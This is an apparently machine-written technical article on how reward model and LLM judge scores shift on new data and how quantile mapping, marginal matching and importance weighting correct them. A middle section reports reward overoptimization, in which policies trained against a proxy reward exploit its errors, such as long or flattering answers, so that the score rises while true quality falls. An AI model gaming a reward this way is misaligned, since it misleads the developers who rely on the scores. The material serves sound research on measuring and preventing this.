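# Correcting reward model scores under distribution shift with quantile mapping, marginal matching and importance weighting

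## What does a reward model score measure, and what can shift after training?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that stands in for a person's judgment of how good the response is. Developers usually build one by training a language model on human choices between pairs of responses. They then use its scores where asking people every time would cost too much. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a second language model, the policy, to produce responses that score higher. An LLM judge does a similar job without the special training. It is a general language model that a developer prompts to rate responses, often from one to five.

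Developers fit or check a reward model on one collection of prompts and responses, the source distribution, and apply it to another, the target distribution. When the two differ, scores can drift, spread out or bunch together, and the meaning of a given score can change. One correction, quantile mapping, replaces a score with the reference value that has the same percentile rank. It is a form of marginal matching, which makes two pooled distributions of scores or of a model's internal features equal. Importance weighting leaves the scores unchanged and gives more weight, in training or evaluation, to source items that resemble the target. Whether any of these methods helps depends on what the score originally measured.

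### Training on pairwise choices

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contract workers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The training set for the reward model had about 33,000 prompts.

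To turn choices into numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. Write r(a) for the score of response a and r(b) for the score of response b to the same prompt. Then

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that a rater picks a about 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. The difference in scores is thus the log odds of the human choice. Training adjusts the model to make the average of

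−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

as small as possible over all the pairs. If the chosen response leads by two points the pair adds 0.13 to the loss; if it trails by two points the pair adds 2.13.

A reward model score predicts how certain people, under certain instructions, would choose. Those people do not always agree. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. When the team split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6 percent of choices by the group left out. The drop is small, but some of what the models learned was specific to the labellers they were trained on.

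### The constant that training leaves free

Every term of the loss contains a difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose that someone adds a number c(x) to all the scores for prompt x, with a different number for each prompt. For any two responses,

[r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

The constant cancels, so the loss doesn't change. Suppose two responses to a request for a sonnet score 2.0 and 0.5, and two responses to a tax question score −1.0 and −3.0. Adding 4 to both tax scores gives 3.0 and 1.0. The new model ranks each pair the same way and fits the human choices equally well, so the training data don't favour either version. But the highest-scoring of the four responses is now a tax answer instead of a sonnet.

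Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and call this ambiguity a "well-known under-specification issue". They prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy under the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises distance from a reference policy. Under the optimal policy, a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies all these products by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

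The free constant matters only when rewards are compared across prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that average reward cannot define how hard a prompt is unless the prompts share common anchors, since adding a constant shifts a prompt's average without changing its optimal policy. Multiplying the scores by a factor that varies with the prompt causes the same problem and also changes the balance between reward and penalty. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) encounters the problem in fairness work, where one might want equal average rewards for paired prompts with different demographic wording. Adding a constant to one prompt's scores changes the difference between the two averages but not the reward model's training objective.

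Ouyang and colleagues did normalise their scores: they added a single bias so that the responses written by their labellers averaged zero. That settles one number for the whole model and leaves the individual prompts as they were. Two other approaches do constrain the constants. One is to ask raters to compare responses to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to rule out; a pair that spans prompts x and x′ puts c(x) − c(x′) into the loss. The other is to train on absolute ratings by regression, that is, to penalise the squared gap between score and rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show that this loss pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. (A variant, which Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, uses, predicts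 several percentiles of the rating for each response. Quantile regression of this sort is a way of training a reward model and has little in common with quantile mapping.)

Pairwise training leaves a free constant in each prompt's scores, but a trained model's offsets may well carry information, because one network scores all prompts with the same weights. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than within them. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, the share was 34 to 64 percent for six released reward models and about zero for the human ratings. This gap suggests that the models' scores contain large meaningless offsets, but the free constant cannot be the only cause, because three of the six models were trained on absolute ratings. On the older HelpSteer set, where human ratings do differ between prompts, subtracting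 an estimate of each prompt's average score made selection across prompts worse. Raw scores therefore seem to be partly comparable across prompts in practice, though pairwise training does not guarantee it.

How much an unknown constant per prompt matters depends on how the score is used. Reinforcement learning, which uses the score to train the policy, and best-of-n sampling, which uses it to pick one of several responses to the same prompt, can both tolerate such a constant. It is a problem for filtering, because a developer who keeps the top 30 percent of a mixed pool as training data is comparing responses to different prompts. It is also a problem for monitoring, because a team that tracks a deployed system's average score, or the share of responses above a threshold, is comparing this month's prompts with last month's.

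### Three ways for the data to change

Let x be a prompt, y a response and h the human judgment of it. The probability of meeting all three together factors into

P(x, y, h) = P(x) · π(y | x) · P(h | x, y).

In the product P(x) π(y | x) P(h | x, y), P(x) is the distribution of prompts, π(y | x) is the policy that generates the responses, and P(h | x, y) is the distribution of human judgments of a response to a given prompt. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the same product for pairs of responses, with one policy term for each response and a final term for the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

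**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) or π(y | x) while P(h | x, y) stays the same. New languages are the clearest example. The InstructGPT prompts were over 96 percent English, and a reward model trained on such data may later have to score French. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) built such a test in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* by machine-translating English summarisation data into French, Spanish and German. They translated prompts and responses separately as well as together, which separates the effect of a change in P(x) from that of a change in π(y | x). This is pure covariate shift only if the better of two English summaries is still the better one after translation, which is a reasonable assumption, though a poor translation could violate it.

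Covariate shift does harm even though people judge each response as before, because the reward model only approximates their judgment and tends to be most accurate on responses like those in its training data. Suppose that it scores one type of response two points too high and gets all the others right. If that type makes up 1 percent of the training data, the average error there is 0.02 points. If it makes up 30 percent of the responses in use, the average error is 0.6 points. Ackermann and colleagues argue more generally that the best fit to responses from the original policy may not be the best fit to responses from a later one, and that more data from the original policy will not close the gap. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound with the same structure, in which the reward model's error on its training distribution is amplified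 by a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that distribution.

**Label shift** comes from factoring the joint distribution the other way round, as P(h) · P(x, y | h). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as a change in the distribution of labels while the distribution of features given the label remains constant. For a reward model, the mix of good and bad responses changes while the distribution of scores within each quality level stays the same. A better policy can cause this if it writes the same sorts of good and bad answers as the old one, but a larger share of good ones.

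A better policy also changes π(y | x), so Ackermann and colleagues classify policy change as covariate shift. If every response has a fixed quality, policy change can be both covariate shift and label shift, because making good responses more frequent changes neither P(h | x, y) nor P(x, y | h). But the label shift assumption is fragile when the policy has been trained against the reward model itself. That training favours responses the model scores too highly, so mediocre answers start to get higher scores than mediocre answers did before. Taken far enough, this becomes overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

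**Concept shift** is a change in P(h | x, y), meaning that people judge the same response to the same prompt differently. A change in rater guidelines can cause it, as in the InstructGPT project. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, but the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A detailed answer to a harmful request could win under the training instructions and lose under the evaluation instructions. Its score would be the same in both cases, because the reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the response. If only the guidelines change, the distribution of scores stays the same, so a correction that uses scores alone cannot detect the shift.

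The source data may not even have one stable P(h | x, y). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose judgment varies with their state during annotation, so that the reward model fits a mixture of preferences. If the variation is independent across raters and over time and centred on a stable preference, it behaves like extra noise. A persistent bias may not average out, and the reward model's scores would then include it from the start.

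### Pooled scores and what they hide

The marginal distribution of scores is the distribution of scores across all items, ignoring which item got which score. A histogram of last week's scores estimates it. Estimating it requires no human judgment, so it is easy to monitor.

Calibration compares scores with human judgments. A score is calibrated if it matches the average outcome among items with that score. For a judge on a five-point scale, responses with a score of 4 should have an average human rating of 4. For a pairwise reward model, LeVine and colleagues use the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the response the model favours. Among pairs where that probability is 80 percent, the model should agree with the human choice 80 percent of the time. To summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error, they sort the pairs into ten bins by this probability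 and average the gap between probability and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size.

Conditional error is the average gap between score and true quality among items that share a feature, such as a score, a prompt type or a language. Calibration is the special case in which the shared feature is the score, and a calibrated judge can still have errors on other features. Suppose a judge rates code half a point too high and letters half a point too low, and the two are equally common at every score. The errors cancel, so the judge is perfectly calibrated on the pool. If it then rates only code, its scores are half a point too high throughout, although no response's score or true quality has changed.

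A two-by-two table of score (high or low) against quality (good or bad) can distinguish the marginal distribution from the relation between score and quality. Each row below is one such table, written on a single line, for 100 invented responses.

| Population | High score: good / bad | Low score: good / bad | Share scored high | Good among high scores | Good among low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
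| Source data | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| New prompts, same meaning of scores | 64 / 16 | 4 / 16 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Same share of high scores, relation gone | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Better policy, pure label shift | 64 / 4 | 16 / 16 | 68% | 94% | 50% |

With the new prompts, the marginal distribution shifts from 50 percent high scores to 80, but a high score still means the same thing, so the change in the histogram is no cause for alarm. When the relation between score and quality is lost, the histogram and the overall number of good responses are the same as in the source data, but the score no longer tells good responses from bad. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a parallel example with a robot-like agent and a camera. At first, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.7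 and the camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The observation "left" has probability 0.7 both times, but after the change it means that the agent is on the right.

In the row for the better policy, good responses still get a high score 80 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent, as in the source data. But the share of high-scoring responses that are good rises from 80 to 94 percent, because more of the responses are good overall. Saying that the relation between score and quality "holds" is therefore ambiguous unless the direction is specified. Label shift, as in this row, preserves the distribution of scores given quality, whereas the row for the new prompts preserves the distribution of quality given the score.

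### Two correction tasks that look alike

People use the phrase "calibrating the scores" for two jobs that need different data.

One task is to put judge scores on the human rating scale using some labelled items. A judge may be stricter than people or avoid the ends of the scale, and a modest set of responses with both judge scores and human ratings is enough to estimate a correction. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, do this on five datasets with five-point scales. Their quantile map matches the distribution of judge scores in the labelled set to that of the human ratings. They held out about 30 percent of the data, including its human ratings, and measured the error of the corrected scores on it. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) similarly fits a regression and then a monotone map to the human scale on a labelled calibration set, freezes both, and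 applies them to new items.

The other job is to put deployment scores back on their training-time scale without using labels. The reference is the reward model's own score distribution on the source data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a threshold chosen to keep 30 percent of responses on one part of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2 for five of six reward models. A quantile map would bring the share back to 30 percent by construction, but this may be the wrong correction. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the responses are better or the reward model is giving higher scores to responses of the same quality. In the table's better-policy case, forcing the share of high scores from 68 percent back to 50 would demote 18 responses, about 17 of them good.

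The map uses the same arithmetic in both jobs, which is probably why people confuse them. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a benchmark of personality traits in language models, falls between the two. It converts an LLM judge's score to a percentile rank, then takes the value at that rank in a distribution of questionnaire scores from a baseline of 94 people. This puts the score on a human scale, but the map uses no human ratings of the text the judge scored. *ActTraitBench* claims that the mapping neutralises the judge's systematic bias, which would follow only if the language models' traits had the same spread as those of the human sample.

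Human ratings of the scored items define the target and show when a correction has failed. Without them, a matched histogram is no evidence of success, since the map guarantees the match. The results of Subasic and colleagues apply to the labelled task. They drew their labelled sets and test items from the same datasets, so they did not test a correction that, without labels, carries a reward model's training-time scale over to new kinds of prompts.

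## How far do scores and their accuracy move on new data?

A reward model's score distribution, ranking accuracy and calibration can change largely independently on new data. If every French response gets 2 points too many, the score distribution shifts but the ranking of French responses stays the same. If all scores double, a one-point lead becomes a two-point lead and the implied confidence rises from 73 to 88 percent, so calibration changes but accuracy doesn't. Accuracy can also fall while the score distribution stays the same. Most studies of shift measure only one or two of these quantities, and a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about another.

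### Translated prompts and translated responses

In their 2023 translation test, LeVine and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration but not the score distribution. They used a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project to pick the better of two summaries, and counted a pick as correct if it matched the human choice between the English originals. The figures for translated text are averages over the three languages.

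| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and made calibration worse, while translating the prompts lowered accuracy by only 2.0 points and slightly improved calibration.

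Expected calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. But if the model is overconfident in every bin, the error equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding the error and accuracy columns gives a rough estimate of average confidence. The estimate is about 87 percent for English text, 86 percent for translated responses and 81 percent for translated prompts. On this assumption, accuracy fell 6.6 points with translated responses while confidence barely changed. With translated prompts, confidence fell by more than the 2-point drop in accuracy, which would explain the better calibration.

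To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Changing a small share of the words in the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence. Changing a large share lowered confidence too, and calibration was better than on clean English text. Better calibration doesn't mean the model was working well, since a model that gives 50 percent to every pair and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero. It is also unclear whether the human choices still apply to badly scrambled summaries. Translation gave results similar to changing around 15 percent of the words, a level at which confidence is misleading.

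Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the team expected. This reward model seems to score summaries largely without using the text they summarise. Shifted responses may therefore have done more harm than shifted prompts partly because of this model or the summarisation task, so the result may not hold for reward models in general.

### Rewording and new subjects

How a reward model computes its score also affects how well its accuracy carries over. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare two designs. An explicit reward model has an extra output layer that turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and response into a score. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score is

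β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

which measures how much more probable the response is under a trained language model π than under a reference model π_ref. This is the reward that Direct Preference Optimization trains without ever computing it separately. The team trained both kinds on the same preferences, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit: accuracy | Implicit: accuracy |
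|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different maths set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so the chat figures measure agreement with a stronger model rather than with people. The maths and code sets pair correct answers with incorrect ones. GPT-4.1 rewrote the responses for the paraphrased and translated versions, which keep the original labels.

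Razin and colleagues explain the sensitivity to wording by working out what one training step does to the score of some other response. If the internal representations h stay fixed, a step on a pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ changes an explicit model's score for a new response in proportion to the inner product

⟨h(new), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)⟩.

A paraphrase of y⁺ tends to have a representation close to that of y⁺, so in an explicit model its score rises too. In an implicit model the change also depends on which words the two responses share, and a paraphrase in different words can lose score when y⁺ gains. The team tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Both kinds of model learned to rank agreement above disagreement without error. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only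 about 2 percent right and ranked the rest backwards.

The implicit models trained on chat were more accurate on maths and code than on their own test set. This may be because it is easier to tell a right answer from a wrong one than to predict which of two decent chat responses GPT-4 would prefer. New data is therefore not necessarily harder, and a difference in accuracy between two datasets depends on both the shift and the difficulty of the pairs.

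Razin and colleagues give no calibration figures, but they report the average gap between the two scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of scores on that dataset. For explicit reward models trained on chat, this gap went from 1.01 to 0.98 when the responses were paraphrased or translated, while accuracy fell by almost 9 points, so monitoring the gap would not have revealed the drop in accuracy. Because they divide by each dataset's own standard deviation, the figures can't show whether the scores as a whole rose, fell or spread out.

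### Scores that move while rankings hold

The clearest evidence comes from *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), which tested four LLM judges and four trained reward models on the same prompts and responses in professional human translations across 23 languages. Because the content is the same, a difference in average score between languages is a scoring error, unless translators made the responses better or worse. The judges' averages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew scoring highest and several Western European languages lowest. The reward models scored English lowest, and their scores rose as a language's share of web text fell (rank correlation −0.81).

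Ranking accuracy barely reflected this, staying mostly above 90 percent when measured against the benchmark's original labels. But when Zhou and colleagues applied one threshold to all languages, set at the median score, the share of responses above it differed by up to 43 percentage points. On safety prompts, one Skywork reward model ranked 93 percent of English pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian pairs correctly, yet 23 percent of English responses passed the threshold and 67 percent of Ukrainian ones did. In one of those prompts, the user asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The model ranked the better response first in both languages, but the response that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

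A fixed offset per language would produce this pattern. It would not explain why accuracy fell in the study by LeVine and colleagues, where both summaries in a pair were in the same language. Their machine translations may have blurred the difference between two summaries, and their reward model was older and smaller than those in the 2026 test. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors mattered most.

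Not every reward model shows such differences in its averages. *CroCo* (2026), which trains policies on their own multilingual outputs, reports similar means and standard deviations across languages for a newer Skywork model. However, the policies wrote the responses separately in each language. If they write worse in languages with little training data, and the reward model gives higher scores for the same quality in those languages, the two effects could offset each other. Alternatively, the newer reward model may have less of this bias. Separating these explanations requires scoring the same content in several languages, as *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) does with responses to questions of cultural common sense in ten languages. Score consistency varied a good deal across reward models and prompt languages, and better-performing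 models were more consistent.

Video reward models have similar problems. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of six released models with human ratings from one to five. VideoReward and VideoScore-v1.1 put most videos near the bottom of the scale, whereas VisionReward and VideoScore2 put many near the top. UnifiedReward's scores formed a few narrow peaks. Only Q-Scorer used a broad range, and its average still differed from the human average. Some of these differences may come from converting the models' different native scales to one-to-five. The paper also didn't compare these scores with each model's scores on its own training data, so the results don't show how much of the mismatch arose because the videos were new.

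Despite its more natural-looking score distribution, Q-Scorer ranked videos less accurately than VideoScore2. Averaged over ten aspects of video quality, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.35, against 0.43 for VideoScore2, although its linear correlation was slightly higher.

Tang and colleagues also found that spread, offset and ranking did not always improve together within a single model. When they asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down a rating, its ratings averaged 4.75, about 1.1 points above the human average, and it gave both videos the same rating in 182 of 240 pairs. Computing an average rating from the model's probabilities for the digits one to five removed all but one tie. Adding a rubric then raised the standard deviation from 0.26 to 0.47, but it moved the average further from the human one. Accuracy on pairs fell from 79.5 to 75.4 percent, a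 difference of about ten pairs that could be chance. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and about a thousand videos, a rubric raised the linear correlation with human ratings from 0.49 to 0.59, but the model's average rating went from 0.40 points below the human average to 0.58 points below it.

### Shift that the policy causes

The researchers chose the new data in these tests, but during reinforcement learning the policy produces it, and the reward model's errors influence what the policy produces. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Among responses that score 4 points above average, 2 of those points come from quality and 2 from error, on average. Training for a higher score therefore favours error as much as quality.

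In this simple case, quality keeps rising, but half as fast as the score. Overoptimization, where quality falls as the score rises, happens only when the highest scores come mainly from responses that the reward model scores far too high, such as long or flattering answers that were rare before training. Ackermann and colleagues try to correct for the change in the policy by reweighting the training comparisons.

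The first systematic measurement of overoptimization was *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao and colleagues. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled the comparisons on which the team trained other reward models, called proxies, and it graded the policies that they then optimized against those proxies. The gold labels were thus a model's judgments throughout. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average, over the policy's responses, of the log of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. With d for the square root of this divergence, the gold reward gained through reinforcement learning follows

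R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and of its training set. The gain peaks where its derivative, α − β log d − β, is zero. This happens at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd*. The gain returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times d*, and the KL divergence there is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the policy would gain 1.8 points by a KL divergence of 20 and lose them all by 148.

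Later work gives stronger support for the rise and fall than for this exact curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula to methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same error as a quadratic in d. A distance that is safe for one model may also not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests training without a penalty for leaving the starting model. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at divergences that policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion reached without collapsing. The law of Gao and colleagues also does not specify how the peak moves with the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*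 (2026) takes up this open question.

Current models still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and name the better one. One proxy reward model, which has 4 billion parameters and reasons before it answers, agreed with the gold judge on 83.2 percent of pairs of human-written stories. A policy trained against it rose to 803 points on an Elo scale computed from the gold judge's comparisons, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the earlier version would win about 85 percent of comparisons. Before its judge training, the same proxy agreed with the gold judge on only 60 percent of pairs, yet the policy trained against that version scored 542 at step 460.

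Static accuracy predicted policy ratings poorly in other runs too. Proxies that answer without reasoning were less accurate on the fixed pairs than those that reason, but they produced policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of proxy were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge in all these runs was a 32-billion-parameter model that Raychev and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes, and it matched the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. Nobody checked it against readers on the stories that the policies wrote late in training, which are new data for the gold judge too. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

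Mathematics avoids this difficulty, because an answer key does not become less reliable during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter model's probability that an answer is correct as the reward. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and then froze it. While a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained for 100 steps, they checked all 25,600 of its answers against the key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers throughout. The expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The policy's accuracy on a held-out set rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, about as much as when the answer key itself was the reward.

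So a reward can stay accurate while the policy changes, at least for a while. This evidence comes from a single run by the company that built the reward. The run covered 3,200 prompts, compared with roughly 88,000 in 460 steps of the story-writing runs, so it doesn't rule out a later decline.

The gap also depended on the problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the average probability was 0.28 and the true share of correct answers was 0.17. Label shift explains part of this gap. In the calibration data, 36 percent of answers were correct. If only that share changed, to 17 percent, the odds of a correct answer at any given score would be multiplied by (0.17/0.83)/(0.36/0.64), or 0.36, and a score that used to mean 50 percent would mean 27 percent. But pure label shift would not change the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random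 incorrect one, and that chance fell from 0.96 on the full set of problems to 0.89 on these, so the reward had also become worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Calibration error also varied with subject matter. With the calibration fitted on maths, the error was between 0.07 and 0.09 on general knowledge, instruction following and graduate-level science, but 0.142 on code. Before calibration, the model gave 487 programs more than a 90 percent chance of being correct, and 74 percent of them were correct. Refitting the calibration on 100 labelled programs reduced the error on code to 0.090.

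## How does quantile mapping correct a shifted score distribution?

Reward model scores sometimes shift while the ranking of responses stays the same, as happened with the translated responses that Zhou and colleagues scored in 23 languages. A developer can then correct the scores without changing their order. Quantile mapping does this by matching percentiles, so a response at the 70th percentile of this month's scores gets the score at the 70th percentile of the reference data.

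Write F_new(s) for the share of new scores at or below s, and F_ref(s) for the same share in the reference data. The map is

g(s) = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)),

where F_ref⁻¹(p) is the smallest reference value with at least a share p of the reference data at or below it. If the scores are continuous, the mapped scores have exactly the reference distribution. The percentile rank U = F_new(S) of a randomly drawn new score S is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so

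P(g(S) ≤ t) = P(U ≤ F_ref(t)) = F_ref(t).

### Five scores, worked through

To build the map, a developer collects a sample of new scores and a reference sample of either human ratings or the model's scores on the source data.

Suppose five deployment responses score 1.0, 1.4, 2.0, 2.6 and 4.0, and five source responses score −1.0, −0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 2.0. The developer sorts both samples and pairs the scores by rank. Eighty percent of the deployment scores are at or below 2.6, and 80 percent of the source scores are at or below 0.9, so quantile mapping replaces 2.6 with 0.9.

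| Deployment score | Share at or below | After quantile mapping | After matching mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | −1.0 | −0.76 |
| 1.4 | 40% | −0.2 | −0.37 |
| 2.0 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 2.6 | 80% | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 4.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.14 |

The last column shows a simpler correction. The deployment scores have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.05; the reference scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.01. Matching the two means and the two variances gives

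0.4 + 0.965(s − 2.2).

This formula shifts and rescales every score in the same way, so it can't change the shape of the distribution. The deployment scores still bunch at the low end and trail off at the top. This can change how many responses pass a threshold. If the developer accepts responses that score above 0.8, two of the five reference responses pass. Two deployment responses pass after quantile mapping, but only one passes after matching the mean and variance, because the score of 2.6 becomes 0.79.

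When both distributions are normal, the two corrections are the same. F_new(s) is then Φ((s − μ_new)/σ_new), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and the quantile map simplifies to

g(s) = μ_ref + (σ_ref/σ_new)(s − μ_new).

Matching only the mean and variance is reasonable when the two histograms have similar shapes, because a mean and a variance are easier to estimate from a few dozen scores than a whole curve is.

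### Gaps, ties and extreme scores

A new response will often score between two values in the sample. A score of 2.3 lies halfway between 2.0 and 2.6, so a straight line between their mapped values gives 0.6. With a large sample, the developer doesn't need to keep every score. In *Adapting Quantile Mapping to Bias Correct Solar Radiation Data*, Bailey, Nychka and colleagues (2024) estimate their map at 99 percentiles and join the points with straight lines, which keeps the map increasing.

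Ties are a bigger problem, especially for judges that use a five-point scale. Take an invented judge and the human ratings of the same responses:

| | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 4.1 |
| Humans | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 3.7 |

Seventy percent of the judge's ratings are 4 or lower. The human rating at the 70th percentile is also 4, so the formula maps a 4 to a 4. It also leaves the 3s and 5s unchanged, so the judge's ratings are still 0.4 points too high on average.

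*Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) instead gives tied rewards the average of the values their percentiles would have received. The judge's 4s run from the 20th to the 70th percentile. In that range, two fifths of the human ratings are 3s and three fifths are 4s, so a 4 becomes 3.6. A 3 becomes 2.5 and a 5 becomes 4.67. The corrected scores now average 3.7, matching the human ratings, but they are less spread out. The judge uses only three distinct ratings and the humans use four, so the corrected scores can match the human distribution exactly only if the developer splits tied responses at random.

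Subasic and colleagues offer a version of their method that gives finer scores, and so fewer ties, when the judge provides a probability for each rating. It maps each possible rating, then averages the mapped ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities. If a 4 maps to 3 and a 5 maps to 4, a response with a 70 percent chance of a 4 and a 30 percent chance of a 5 gets 3.3, while one with an even chance of each gets 3.5.

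Mapping a score outside the sample's range requires a guess. If the next deployment response scores 5.0, the formula maps it to 2.0, the same value it gives a score of 4.0, so the order of all responses above 4.0 is lost. Bailey and colleagues instead extend the line through the last two distinct points. Here that line has a slope of 1.1/1.4, so 5.0 becomes 2.79. To avoid physically impossible values for solar radiation, they first divide it by its clear-sky maximum and stretch that ratio onto an unbounded scale, then convert back after mapping. A developer could do the same for a judge whose ratings must stay between one and five.

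Extending a line beyond the top of a sample can produce badly wrong estimates. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the highest risk scores in a large deployment from the highest scores in a small evaluation. They fit a line to the top evaluation scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is, estimating that a fraction i/(M + 1) of inputs would reach the i-th highest of M scores. On toxic prompts from real users, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. Forecasts are too low, for instance, when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation lacks. They didn't test quantile maps, but a linearly extended map relies on a similar assumption, that the trend at the top of the sample continues beyond it. This assumption matters more in reinforcement learning, because training raises the scores of responses and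 may push many of them past the top of the sample.

### Fixed curves and moving references

The reference can also be a theoretical distribution. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* maps the rewards in each group to a standard normal distribution. In a group of N, the method uses (rank − 0.5)/N as the percentile, which keeps the top reward below the 100th percentile, where a normal distribution has no finite value. In a group of five, the top reward is at the 90th percentile and becomes 1.28, however far it was above the others.

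*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) maps scores to a uniform distribution, using a separate map for each prompt. A response's new reward is the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score the same or lower. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change these shares, so the map removes the constant that pairwise training leaves undetermined.

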